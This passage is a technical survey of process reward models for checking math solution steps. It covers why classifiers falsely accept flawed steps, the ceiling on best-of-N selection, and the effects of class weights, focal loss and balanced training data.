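On Omni-MATH, the released Math-Shepherd classifier passes 73.0% of error-free solutions, compared with 95.0% for the version that Zhang and colleagues trained on the published data. Labels can't explain why the released classifier differs from this and other versions trained on that data. The released model is based on Mistral-7B, while Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the training details also differ. A weaker base model may be less certain about unfamiliar solutions and give them middling scores, which a fixed threshold turns into rejections.

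Classifiers also show these biases in where they report errors. Li, Yu and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd-7B tends to report errors too early and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B too late. The early reports are consistent with Monte Carlo labeling, which gives correct first steps low labels on hard problems. They suggest that the Qwen classifier does better because it was trained on human labels, but Zhang and colleagues trained it on automatic labels, keeping only solutions on which Monte Carlo and a judge agreed.

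### Does imbalance cause false acceptance?

Imbalance probably contributes, mainly by raising scores relative to a fixed threshold, but none of the experiments here isolates its effect. Most change more than one thing at once.

| Change | What else changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels replace Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions | class ratio, and where each solution is cut off | error-free Omni-MATH solutions passed: 54.4% to 95.4% |
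| Further training on balanced pairs with cross-entropy | amount and content of training data | false acceptance on PRMBench: 69.3% to 67.3% |
| Pairwise loss replaces cross-entropy on the same pairs | meaning of a fixed threshold | false acceptance on PRMBench: 67.3% to 61.8% |
| Classifier grows from 7 to 72 billion parameters | probably little else | first errors found on Omni-MATH: 55.2% to 64.8% |
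| gpt-oss-120B reasons for longer | nothing | harmonic mean of accuracies on Hard2Verify: 61.5% to 74.6% |

The balanced-pairs experiment by Agrawal and colleagues is the most direct test, but its small effect doesn't rule out imbalance as a cause. When building their curriculum, they discard pairs in which the existing classifier scores the flawed step higher than the correct one. If they also did this in the balanced-pairs experiment, they left out the worst cases of false acceptance.

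Replacing cross-entropy with a pairwise loss, which rewards the classifier for scoring the correct step above the flawed one, had a larger effect, but it may mostly have shifted the scores relative to the threshold. In a similar run where both rates were reported, false acceptance fell to 61.1% and acceptance of correct steps fell to 92.4%. The separation was 1.18 before the extra training and 1.15 after it, so raising the original classifier's threshold would have had about the same effect.

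The comparison of Monte Carlo and judge labels shows that label noise can produce either bias. The experiment holds the problems, solutions and base model fixed, but it can't separate the effect of noise from that of imbalance, because changing the labeller also changes how many steps are labelled flawed and where the solution is cut.

Agrawal and colleagues plotted both error rates for the same classifier at many thresholds, and lowering one rate raised the other. Only the threshold changed, so it clearly matters, but this experiment can't explain why a classifier separates the classes badly at every threshold.

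Classifiers do worse on unfamiliar material, but it is hard to tell whether the cause is unfamiliarity or difficulty. Zhang and colleagues compared four classifiers, choosing the threshold on GSM8K, and all four found far fewer errors on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues compared error-free solutions with solutions that contain an error but correct it and reach the right answer. The released Math-Shepherd classifier judged 79% of the error-free solutions correctly but only 27% of the self-correcting ones. The Qwen classifier judged 98% and 88% correctly. Self-correcting solutions are rare in older training data, but they may also come from harder problems.

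A model that is weak at checking mathematics can accept flawed steps even if it was never trained on imbalanced step labels. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct are general-purpose models, not step classifiers trained on such labels, yet they accept at least 85% of the flawed steps in Hard2Verify and at least 97% of the correct ones. Pandit and colleagues found that models that are worse at solving hard problems generally accept more flawed steps. In the verdicts they read from one prompted model, it had accepted a general claim that was proved only for a single input.

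The experiment with gpt-oss-120B supports this explanation. With the same weights and test, the model judged steps better when it reasoned for longer. The smaller gpt-oss-20B also improved with longer reasoning, but a majority vote over several short attempts barely helped. An ordinary step classifier outputs its score without written reasoning, so it may be limited in the same way as a model that reasons briefly.

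A larger classifier also finds more errors on ProcessBench, although it accepts slightly fewer error-free Omni-MATH solutions (78.8% vs. 83.0%). On Hard2Verify, the 72B version is better at locating the first error but slightly worse at judging individual steps, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

### The best-of-N ceiling

Agrawal and colleagues prove that false acceptance can limit best-of-N selection however many solutions a developer samples. In their model, the classifier either accepts or rejects a whole solution, and the developer picks at random from those it accepts. Let $p$ be the base rate of correct solutions, $\alpha$ the false acceptance rate and $\beta$ the false rejection rate. The classifier accepts a random solution with probability

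$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

Among $N$ independent solutions, the classifier accepts at least one with probability $1-(1-q)^N$. An accepted solution is correct with probability $p(1-\beta)/q$. If the classifier rejects every solution, the developer picks one of the rejected ones. The chance of choosing a correct solution is therefore

$$P_N = \big[1-(1-q)^N\big]\frac{p(1-\beta)}{q} + (1-q)^N \frac{p\beta}{p\beta+(1-p)(1-\alpha)}.$$

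As $N$ grows, $(1-q)^N$ goes to zero. If there are no false rejections, the limit is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

Suppose half of the solutions are correct. The ceiling is then $0.5/(0.5+0.345) \approx 0.59$ at $\alpha = 0.69$, the Qwen classifier's step-level rate on PRMBench. It rises to 0.68 at $\alpha = 0.47$, the rate after Agrawal and colleagues retrained the classifier with PRISM. At the higher rate, four samples nearly reach the ceiling, so further samples add almost nothing.

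If the classifier never accepts an incorrect solution, the chance of choosing a correct one approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. False rejections only slow this convergence. Even if the classifier rejects half of the correct solutions, the chance is 93% with eight samples and over 99% with sixteen.

But this holds only if $\alpha$ is exactly zero. Otherwise the limit is

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-p}{p}\cdot\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\beta}},$$

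so halving the share of correct solutions that the classifier accepts does as much damage as doubling its false acceptance rate. The Qwen classifier also rejects about 5% of correct steps, and the retrained one about 13%. With these rates as $\beta$, the ceilings fall to 0.58 and 0.65.

### How well the ceiling applies to real classifiers

Real classifiers output continuous scores, and best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, which can remove the ceiling. Suppose the evidence for solutions follows the two normal distributions used earlier for steps, and the threshold accepts 54% of flawed solutions and 98% of correct ones. With $p = 0.5$, picking at random from the accepted solutions finds a correct one at most 64% of the time, while picking the highest-scoring of eight solutions finds one about 96% of the time.

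With continuous scores, the important error rate is how often flawed solutions get the very highest scores. If some plausible mistake reliably scores 0.99, sampling more solutions raises the chance that one of them contains it. A false acceptance rate measured at a threshold of 0.5 can't show whether this happens.

The theorem also applies to one problem at a time, because samples are independent only for a fixed problem. Averaging $p$ over easy and hard problems makes the ceiling look too high. If $p$ is 0.9 on half the problems and 0.1 on the rest, its average is 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.69$, that average gives a ceiling of 0.59, but the average of the per-problem ceilings is 0.53. Averaging $\alpha$ makes the ceiling look too low. If $p = 0.5$ and the classifier accepts every wrong solution on half the problems and none on the others, the average ceiling is 0.75, compared with 0.67 for a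 constant rate of 0.5.

The most important mismatch is that 0.69 and 0.47 are rates for steps, while the theorem uses rates for solutions. Suppose a developer accepts a solution only if the classifier accepts every step. Suppose also that each solution has thirteen steps, each flawed solution has two flawed steps, and the classifier's decisions on different steps are independent. The Qwen classifier would then accept about 29% of flawed solutions and 54% of correct ones. The retrained classifier would accept about 5% of flawed solutions and 17% of correct ones.

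| Solutions sampled | Step rates before retraining | Step rates after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The retrained classifier has a higher maximum performance but is no better with eight samples, because it often rejects all of them. These figures are only illustrative, because verdicts on neighbouring steps aren't really independent and PRMBench errors are artificial.

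In their own best-of-N tests, Agrawal and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total, instead of using the theorem's selection rule. If scores are simply accept or reject, the correct answer eventually wins under this rule when it has more accepted solutions than any one wrong answer. With $p = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.69$ and no false rejections, the correct answer would always win in the limit, because at most 34.5% of all samples are wrong and accepted, so the ceiling of 0.59 would disappear. With $p = 0.3$, it would lose if all the wrong solutions shared one answer, because 48% of samples would be wrong and accepted, and only 30% correct and accepted.

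### False rejections over ten steps

False rejections are also a bigger problem than they appear from the step-level rates. The table shows how often a fully correct ten-step solution would pass with no false rejections, assuming the verdicts on its steps are independent.

| Classifier and benchmark | Correct steps accepted | Correct ten-step solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, PRMBench | 95.4% | 62% |
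| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Socratic-PRMBench | 90.8% | 38% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B, Socratic-PRMBench | 73.3% | 4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, Socratic-PRMBench | 22.7% | almost none |

The same thing happens without a threshold when developers multiply step scores. Suppose a correct solution has nine steps scored 0.95 and one wrongly scored 0.30, for a product of 0.19. A flawed solution has nine correct steps scored 0.95 and one flawed step scored 0.70, for a product of 0.44, so best-of-N selects the flawed solution. If the misjudged step had also scored 0.95, the correct solution would have had a product of 0.60 and been selected.

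If the classifier gives low scores to every solution to a problem, their ranking may not change. False rejections do the most harm when the classifier rejects some correct solutions but accepts flawed ones.

### Guided search and reinforcement learning

In guided search, accepting a flawed step can lead the search down a path from which it may not recover, while rejecting a correct step usually requires more sampling if another correct step is available.

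Accepting flawed steps can have a large effect in reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues use a standard setup that rewards high scores but penalises the model, with strength $\lambda$, for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each step by $e^{r/\lambda}$, up to a common factor, where $r$ is the step's score. With $\lambda = 0.1$, raising a flawed step's score from 0.3 to 0.9 makes it about 400 times as likely relative to the alternatives.

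Only differences between scores matter in this formula. If a classifier raises the score of every possible next step by the same amount, the trained model doesn't change. False acceptance therefore does harm when a flawed step scores close to or above the correct alternatives. A false acceptance rate at a fixed threshold doesn't directly measure the difference between these scores.

### Why best-of-N accuracy can hide poor error detection

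The four classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on different labels rank very differently when used to choose among eight solutions.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, their own | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The classifier trained on human labels is the best at detecting errors but only third-best at selecting among eight responses. The best-of-8 differences are small, and none of the four classifiers beats majority voting, which scores 66.2%. Song and colleagues also report that step-level and outcome-level results are inconsistent.

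One reason is that best-of-N evaluation checks only the final answer. Rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a flawed step never raises a classifier's score, and it lowers the score if the classifier then chooses a solution with a wrong answer.

Weak step classifiers rarely catch errors in solutions that still reach the correct final answer. On the 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench, the classifier trained on Math-Shepherd found the error in 1.2%, and the one trained on human labels found it in 28.2%. Yet when each classifier is used to pick the best of eight sampled solutions, the resulting accuracies differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

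Classifiers' Best-of-N scores also can't differ much. In about a quarter of the test problems, none of the eight solutions has the right answer, so the choice among them doesn't affect the score. The same is true when all eight are right.

Finally, a classifier can do well by judging the answer and ignoring the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that for four of the released classifiers, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, the last step got the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step's score alone decides how these solutions rank under the minimum rule, and it has more influence than any other step under the product rule.

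## Do loss weights and focal loss help?

Class weights can reduce false acceptance, but with enough data, raising the decision threshold after training can achieve the same effect. Focal loss, which shrinks the loss on easy examples, doesn't move the threshold unless developers add class weights to it. In the clearest test of loss weights on a model that checks steps, the gain was 3.6 points. There is no direct evidence on focal loss in step classifiers.

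### Class weights

Class-weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss on every step labelled flawed by a constant $w$:

$$L_w = -\sum_{t} \big[\, y_t \log r_t + w\,(1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big].$$

For a group of steps of which a share $p$ are correct, this loss is smallest at

$$r = \frac{p}{p + w(1-p)}.$$

Multiplying the loss on flawed steps by $w$ divides the predicted odds that a step is correct by $w$, which subtracts $\log w$ from every log-odds. Sampling flawed steps $w$ times as often would have the same effect on average.

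The usual choice is inverse frequency, which weights each class by one over its number of examples. With 9,000 correct and 1,000 flawed steps, $w$ is 9, which cancels the log-odds shift from the 90:10 base rate. Some developers use the inverse square root of the frequency instead, which gives a $w$ of 3.

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, derive a weight from the idea that examples overlap. They imagine that all possible examples of a class fill a volume $N$ and that each example covers one unit of it. A new example either falls entirely inside the part already covered or entirely outside it. The expected volume covered by $n$ examples is then

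$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N},$$

and each class gets a weight proportional to $1/E_n$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives equal weights, and letting $\beta$ approach 1 gives inverse frequency.

The right $\beta$ depends on the size of the dataset. With 10,000 steps, $\beta = 0.9999$ gives flawed steps 6.2 times the weight of correct ones. VisualPRM400K-v1.1 has about 113,000 flawed and three million correct steps, so at the same $\beta$ the effective sample count of both classes is almost at its maximum of 10,000, and the weights are practically equal. A $\beta$ of 0.999999 would give flawed steps about 9 times the weight of correct ones, compared with 27 times under inverse-frequency weighting.

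The table shows the results of these methods on the 90:10 data and normally distributed evidence used earlier. The classifier has unlimited training data, but the weights are based on 10,000 steps. The threshold is 0.5 unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Weight of a flawed step | Flawed steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 1 | 54% | 2% |
| Effective number, β = 0.999 | 1.6 | 45% | 3% |
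| Inverse square root | 3 | 33% | 6% |
| Effective number, β = 0.9999 | 6.2 | 21% | 12% |
| Inverse frequency | 9 | 16% | 16% |
| Plain cross-entropy, threshold 0.9 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1 | 54% | 2% |

None of these methods changes the ranking of steps in this ideal case. With limited data or a model that can't fit everything, class weights can change the ranking, because training prioritizes fitting the heavily weighted steps. That can help if the model would otherwise fit rare errors poorly. But at $w = 9$, a tenth of the steps carries half of the total weight, so accidental features of those 1,000 steps also have more influence.

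### Moving the cut-off after training

Developers can get the same shift without retraining by subtracting $\log w$ from each log-odds or by raising the threshold from 0.5 to $w/(1+w)$. The threshold can also reflect how harmful each type of error is. If accepting a flawed step is nine times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, and the scores are accurate probabilities for the steps being scored, the best threshold is 0.9.

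On PRMBench, raising the original Qwen classifier's threshold might work almost as well as retraining it with PRISM, the method of Agrawal and colleagues. The retrained classifier accepts 87.3% of correct steps and rejects 52.9% of flawed ones. If scores are roughly normal, the original classifier would reject about 51% of flawed steps with its threshold raised to accept the same share of correct ones.

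For ReasonEval-7B, the same calculation suggests that raising the original model's threshold would work better than PRISM training. The retrained model accepts 86.4% of correct steps and rejects 38.3% of flawed ones, while the original with a higher threshold would reject about 42% of flawed steps at the same acceptance rate. However, Agrawal and colleagues plot both error rates across thresholds, and the retrained Qwen classifier shows a better trade-off there, so the normal approximation may understate the benefit of retraining Qwen.

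PRISM's ProcessBench results also resemble the effect of changing the threshold. On OlympiadBench, the third round of training raised the share of first errors found from 54.6% to 58.5%, but lowered the share of error-free solutions passed from 85.5% to 72.6%. F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8.

Changing the threshold has no effect when developers use the scores directly, as in reinforcement learning, but shifting the log-odds has an effect because it changes the differences between scores. For example, if two possible next steps score 0.99 and 0.90, lowering their log-odds by log 9 changes the scores to 0.92 and 0.50. In the formula for the ideal trained model given earlier, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor favoring the better step then rises from about 2.5 to about 65.

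### Focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed focal loss for finding objects in photographs. Their detector considers around 100,000 candidate locations per image, and only a few contain an object. Write $p_t$ for the probability that the classifier gives to an example's label, so that $p_t = r$ for a step labelled correct and $1-r$ for one labelled flawed. Focal loss is

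$$FL = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma} \log p_t.$$

At $\gamma = 0$, focal loss is plain cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues found that $\gamma = 2$ worked best. With that setting, a step keeps 1% of its cross-entropy loss if the classifier gives its label a probability of 0.9, and 81% if the probability is 0.1.

| Probability given to the label | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Pull on the log-odds, cross-entropy | Pull, focal loss |
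|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.00105 | 0.10 | 0.0029 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.865 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Ratio | 22 | 1,770 | 9 | 380 |

The last two columns give the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds, which determines how strongly training moves the score. The ratio of these derivatives rises from 9 to 380, a smaller increase than in the ratio of losses but still a large one.

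Focal loss was designed to keep many easy examples from swamping the few hard ones, which is less of a problem for step data than for object detection. Suppose a detector has 1,000 easy background locations for every object, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at each location but 0.1 for the object. The locations' total cross-entropy is then 46 times the object's. With the same probabilities, 9 easy steps have less than half the total loss of one hard step, and 27 have about 1.2 times as much.

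Focal loss also treats the two classes alike, so it doesn't correct the base rate. For a group of steps of which a share $p$ are correct, setting the derivative to zero at $\gamma = 2$ gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{h(r)}{h(1-r)}, \qquad h(r) = r^2\big[r - 2(1-r)\log(1-r)\big].$$

The solution $r$ rises with $p$ and equals 0.5 when $p$ does, so with unlimited data the classifier accepts the same steps as one trained with plain cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues added class weights to focal loss, which improved accuracy slightly. In the example, focal loss with a weight of 9 gives the same 16% error rates as inverse-frequency weighting.

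Any benefit from focal loss alone must come from how a real model learns from finite data. The model might learn to detect subtle errors better if obvious steps contribute less to the loss, provided the labels on the difficult steps are correct.

### What happens to the scores as probabilities

Both methods distort the scores if developers read them as probabilities in the training population. The table shows the score that minimises each loss.

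| True probability that the step is correct | Cross-entropy | Weight of 9 on flawed steps | Focal loss, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The weighted scores are correct probabilities for a population with equal numbers of correct and flawed steps, and adding log 9 to their log-odds restores the original probabilities. Focal loss instead pulls scores towards 0.5. This might offset overconfidence in a network that has memorised its training data, but it makes a well-calibrated classifier underconfident.

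Underconfidence can change best-of-N choices when developers multiply step scores. A solution with ten steps that are each correct with probability 0.99 has a true product of 0.90, and one with two steps at 0.90 has a true product of 0.81, so the longer solution is better. Under focal loss the products are about 0.19 and 0.48, so best-of-N picks the shorter one. Developers can avoid this by converting the scores back with the equation above before multiplying them.

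### Class weights with wrong labels

Class weights can correct the cut-off even when many labels are wrong, provided that the flip rates are fixed. Inverse-frequency weights accept a step if the probability of its getting the label "correct" exceeds the overall share of "correct" labels. With flip rates $a$ and $b$ and a true base rate $\pi$, that condition is

$$a + (1-a-b)\,p > a + (1-a-b)\,\pi.$$

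If $a + b$ is less than 1, this simplifies to $p > \pi$, which is the rule the same weights would give with perfect labels. The developer doesn't need to know $a$ or $b$. In the earlier example with 10% flawed steps and flip rates of 40% and 5%, the classifier accepted 80% of flawed steps at a threshold of 0.5. Weights based on the noisy label counts would reduce this to 16%, but the classifier would also reject 16% of correct steps.

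Loss weights can make results worse when the labels come from Monte Carlo estimation, because the flip rates aren't fixed. In the earlier mix of easy and hard problems, about a quarter of the labels are "flawed", so the inverse-frequency weight is about 3. This weight lowers the score of a correct step on a hard problem from 0.57 to 0.30, but it lowers the score of a flawed step on an easy problem only from 0.996 to 0.988. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now rejects the correct step and still accepts the flawed one.

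Even with fixed flip rates, a larger $w$ amplifies wrong "flawed" labels just as much as right ones.

### Focal loss with wrong labels

Focal loss treats a hard step and a mislabelled step the same way. Suppose a classifier rightly gives Maya's step 3 a score of 0.1, but the hard Monte Carlo label is 1 because two continuations recovered. The classifier gives that label a probability of 0.1, so the step keeps 81% of its cross-entropy loss and pushes the score up more strongly than it would under cross-entropy. Its loss equals that of 1,770 correctly labelled steps scored at 0.9.

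Focal loss can greatly increase the influence of wrong labels across a whole dataset. In a set of 1,000 steps, 100 of them flawed, the same flip rates of 40% for flawed steps and 5% for correct ones produce 85 wrong labels. If a classifier gives every step a probability of 0.9 of belonging to its true class, those wrong labels account for 46% of the total pull on the scores under cross-entropy and 97% under focal loss.

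A robust loss reduces the influence of examples with large errors, and Lin and colleagues themselves say focal loss does the opposite. Cui and colleagues warn that methods that emphasise hard examples also emphasise mislabelled ones.

In the closest available experiment, though, focal loss did no visible harm. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to find names and other entities in text. The classes are heavily imbalanced because most words belong to no entity. The training labels came from language models and contained many mistakes. The scores below are F1 on clean test data, averaged over three sets of noisy labels.

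| Loss | BC5CDR | NoiseBench | OntoNotes | Wikigold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.6 | 73.7 | 58.7 | 62.2 |
| Focal loss | 69.6 | 73.7 | 58.8 | 63.1 |

The tested values of $\gamma$ included zero, so in some cases "focal loss" may have been plain cross-entropy. The result still shows that focal loss brought almost no benefit under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence that a large $\gamma$ is safe.

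### Weights in networks that fit their training data

Class weights can become largely irrelevant when a network fits every training label. Once the network is confident about an example, the cross-entropy is close to $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the log-odds it gives to the label. Multiplying that loss by 9 has the same effect as lowering $z$ by 2.2. If training continues until the log-odds reach 20 or 50, a difference of 2.2 hardly matters, and all the losses approach zero with or without weighting. Stopping early or penalising large network weights prevents this growth, so the class weights keep some influence.

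Long training doesn't always remove the effect. In the CIFAR-100 experiments described earlier, Wang and colleagues trained each network for 200 epochs, or passes over the data. The columns give the ratio between the sizes of the largest and smallest classes.

| Loss | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 45.5% | 41.6% | 36.8% |
| Inverse frequency | 47.7% | 38.2% | 25.3% |
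| Inverse square root | 47.9% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Effective number | 48.1% | 43.3% | 39.1% |
| Focal loss | 48.7% | 42.1% | 38.2% |

Inverse-frequency weights helped at 50 to 1 but lowered performance by more than 11 points at 200 to 1. The smallest classes at 200 to 1 have only two or three images, so the network probably learned the peculiarities of those images. Effective-number weights and focal loss gave small gains at every ratio. In step data, the flawed class usually has thousands of examples, which makes a similar drop less likely, but many of its labels are wrong.

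Step classifiers trained for one or a few passes on noisy labels are unlikely to fit every label, so loss weights should still affect them, though the effect could be good or bad.

### Evidence from models that check steps

Step classifiers are usually trained without class weights. The sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses plain cross-entropy, and *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes the same loss with a threshold, usually 0.5. Focal loss and class weights don't appear in any known paper on classifiers that output step scores, so there are no ablations to compare. Released training code may still include them as options that the papers don't describe.

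The closest evidence comes from TIM-PRM. In training it, Kuang and colleagues multiplied by $w$ the loss on every solution that contained a flawed step. They removed solutions on which Monte Carlo labels and a judge disagreed, trained on the remaining solutions (about 13,000), and tested the 2-billion-parameter version on VisualProcessBench. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and flawed steps.

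| Weight $w$ | Overall | MMMU | WeMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7 | 51.1 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 58.4 | 52.0 | 59.5 |
| 4 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 63.6 |
| 8 | 60.0 | 53.1 | 58.7 |
| 10 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 58.0 |

The overall score rises with every increase in the weight, and the best weight may be higher than any tested. The scores on MMMU and WeMath, two of the five sources of problems, fluctuate by several points, so a small difference in score is weak evidence that one weight is better than another.

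Kuang and colleagues conclude that weighting makes the model more critical, but they don't report separate accuracies for correct and flawed steps. A change in the cut-off could produce the whole gain. In the 90:10 example, raising $w$ from 1 to 9 leaves the ranking unchanged but lifts macro F1 from 75 to 82 on a test set with 28.5% flawed steps, the same share as in VisualProcessBench.

TIM-PRM also differs from a step classifier in that it writes a plan, sometimes queries a tool about the image, and then writes an analysis and a verdict. The loss weight applies to all of this text. Because the model outputs a verdict rather than a score, developers can't adjust a threshold as easily after training, so weighting during training is more useful than it would be for a classifier.

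Weighting whole solutions is also an imprecise way to balance steps, because it increases the weight of the correct steps in flawed solutions too. Suppose 60 of 100 ten-step solutions are fully correct and the other 40 average 2.5 flawed steps each, so 10% of all steps are flawed. If flawed solutions get a weight of $w = 10$, flawed steps make up 22% of the total weight. That share stays below 25% however large $w$ is.

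Other step models use weights for different purposes. *FreePRM* (2025) trains without true step labels and puts extra weight on the last step of every solution. Raising that weight from 1 to 3 increased its average ProcessBench F1 from 34.3 to 49.1, and higher weights brought no further improvement. The gain probably came from emphasising a step where the final answer makes the label more reliable, rather than from balancing the classes.

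Developers can also learn the weights during training. *DreamPRM* (2025) learns one weight for each subject domain, and *DreamPRM-1.5* (2025) learns one for each training example. Both alternate between training the step model on the weighted data and adjusting the weights to reduce the model's loss on a separate dataset. In principle this can favour informative flawed steps without amplifying wrong labels, which a single class weight can't do. But a weight for a whole domain or solution applies equally to its correct and flawed steps, and errors in the separate dataset would skew the weights.

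## Does choosing more balanced training data help?

Choosing solutions that contain more flawed steps seems to improve a classifier slightly, provided that the labels on the correct steps in those solutions are reliable. In the most thorough experiment, a classifier trained on a tenth of a dataset, chosen this way, was as good as one trained on the full dataset. Repeating flawed solutions had almost no measurable effect. Training on pairs of steps cut false acceptance considerably, but mostly by raising false rejection.

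### Why developers balance whole solutions

A step classifier usually processes a whole solution in one pass and outputs a score at the end of every step. Athena-PRM, the classifier that Wang and colleagues trained in *Athena*, works this way. This saves computation because the model processes the problem and the early steps only once, but it also means that developers can't give it a single step on its own. To train the classifier twice on Maya's faulty subtraction, a developer has to give it the whole solution twice, including the two correct steps before the error.

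Repeating some solutions in the training data can't raise the overall share of flawed steps above the share within those solutions. In VisualPRM400K-v1.1, 7.67% of solutions contain both correct and flawed steps. If these solutions are of average length, showing each of them ten times would raise the overall share of flawed steps from 3.57% to at most 21%, and no number of repetitions could raise it above 46%.

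Masking some of the correct steps avoids this limit. The sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a mask to remove ordinary tokens from the loss. The same mask can remove a correct step's label while keeping the step in the input as context for later ones. If there are nine correct steps for every flawed one, masking a random eight of the nine balances the classes exactly. On average, this has the same effect as a class weight of 9 on flawed steps, but it discards most of the labels on correct steps, so it has no obvious advantage over weighting.

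Masking is more useful when the developer can identify the doubtful labels. *DC-W2S* (2026), which trains step classifiers for reasoning in biology, sorts steps into four patterns by how reliable their labels seem. It builds a training set one solution at a time, always adding the solution richest in the pattern that is furthest below a quarter of the total. It can then mask the labels in a chosen pattern. This selection balances the reliability of the labels but does not directly control the ratio of correct to flawed steps.

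### Repeating flawed solutions

Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on Athena-5K, their set of about 5,000 solutions, repeating the flawed solutions at a different rate for each classifier. They then used each classifier to choose among eight solutions to every problem in MathVista, a set of 1,000 problems with images.

| Copies of each flawed solution | MathVista accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% |
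| 2 | 75.2% |
| 5 | 75.2% |
| 10 | 74.9% |

They conclude that slight repetition helps, and use two copies in their other experiments. But the largest difference is 0.4 points, or four problems out of 1,000. If exactly one of two classifiers picks a right answer on 5% of the problems, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.7 points in a single run. Each figure is an average of five runs, which reduces the chance variation from sampling solutions, but not from the choice of problems, or from training if the five runs used the same trained classifier.

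On WeMath, a second set of problems, doubling the flawed solutions raised the score from 46.2 to 46.4. Neither result shows a real benefit, though a small one remains possible. Best-of-N accuracy is also a poor test of error detection, and Wang and colleagues don't report how repetition changed false acceptance.

### Balancing steps one at a time

Developers can also make each step a separate training example, made up of the problem, the earlier steps and the step to judge. They can then discard correct steps until the classes are equal in size. However, the model has to process the early steps repeatedly. For a ten-step solution, it processes about 5.5 times as much solution text as it would in a single pass.

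*StepWiser* (2025) balances its data this way. It trains a generative judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that match a Monte Carlo label. The table shows the effect of leaving out the balancing on ProcessBench accuracy. The first number in each pair is the accuracy on solutions with wrong final answers, and the second is the accuracy on solutions with right ones.

| Source | Balanced | Unbalanced |
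|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.5 / 80.0 | 42.5 / 95.5 |
| MATH | 62.6 / 72.6 | 41.6 / 80.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.2 / 48.2 | 29.8 / 65.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 49.4 / 50.2 | 29.4 / 49.6 |

Without balancing, the judge accepted far more errors, and its average F1 fell from 60.5 to 47.9. F1 fell by similar amounts under two other rules for turning success rates into labels. The second accuracy rose on every benchmark except Omni-MATH. More than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contain a flawed step, which may be why leniency didn't help there.

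This is the largest effect of balancing in any of these experiments, but it is probably due more to reinforcement learning than to imbalance. The labels were only mildly imbalanced. In *StepWiser*'s example of this labelling rule, 56.5% of steps were labelled correct. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, that base rate would multiply the odds of "correct" by just 1.3. Unlike cross-entropy, however, the all-or-nothing reward favours always giving the more common verdict when the judge can't tell whether a step is right. *StepWiser* reports that continued training strengthened this tendency until the model collapsed.

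Balancing may also reduce accuracy. With the any-success rule, 70.2% of the labels from a smaller model were "correct", so the researchers had to discard many steps with that label to balance the classes. They suspect that the resulting mismatch with the test data lowered the judge's step-level accuracy.

A more direct approach is to build a balanced training set from the start. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) trains classifiers on 40,000 steps from formal logic and formal proofs, half of them flawed, with labels from the proof-checking programs Z3 and Isabelle. On ProcessBench, training raised the area under the ROC curve from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model and from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores above a randomly chosen flawed one, so raising or lowering all scores equally can't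 explain the gain. But the baselines are the same models before any training on step labels, and no classifier was trained on an unbalanced version of the data. The accurate labels or the training itself could therefore account for the whole improvement.

### Three ways to choose a quarter of the data

Li and colleagues compared different selections of the same size. They took a quarter of VisualPRM400K-v1.1 in three ways, working separately within each of its 38 sources of problems:

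- The random quarter keeps the original mix of solutions.
- The low-score quarter consists of the solutions with the lowest average success rates.
- The mixed quarter starts with solutions that contain both correct and flawed labels, and fills any remaining places at random.

Mixed solutions are so rare that randomly chosen solutions fill at least two thirds of the mixed quarter. Li and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-8B, a model that reads text and images, for one pass over each selection and tested it on VisualProcessBench.

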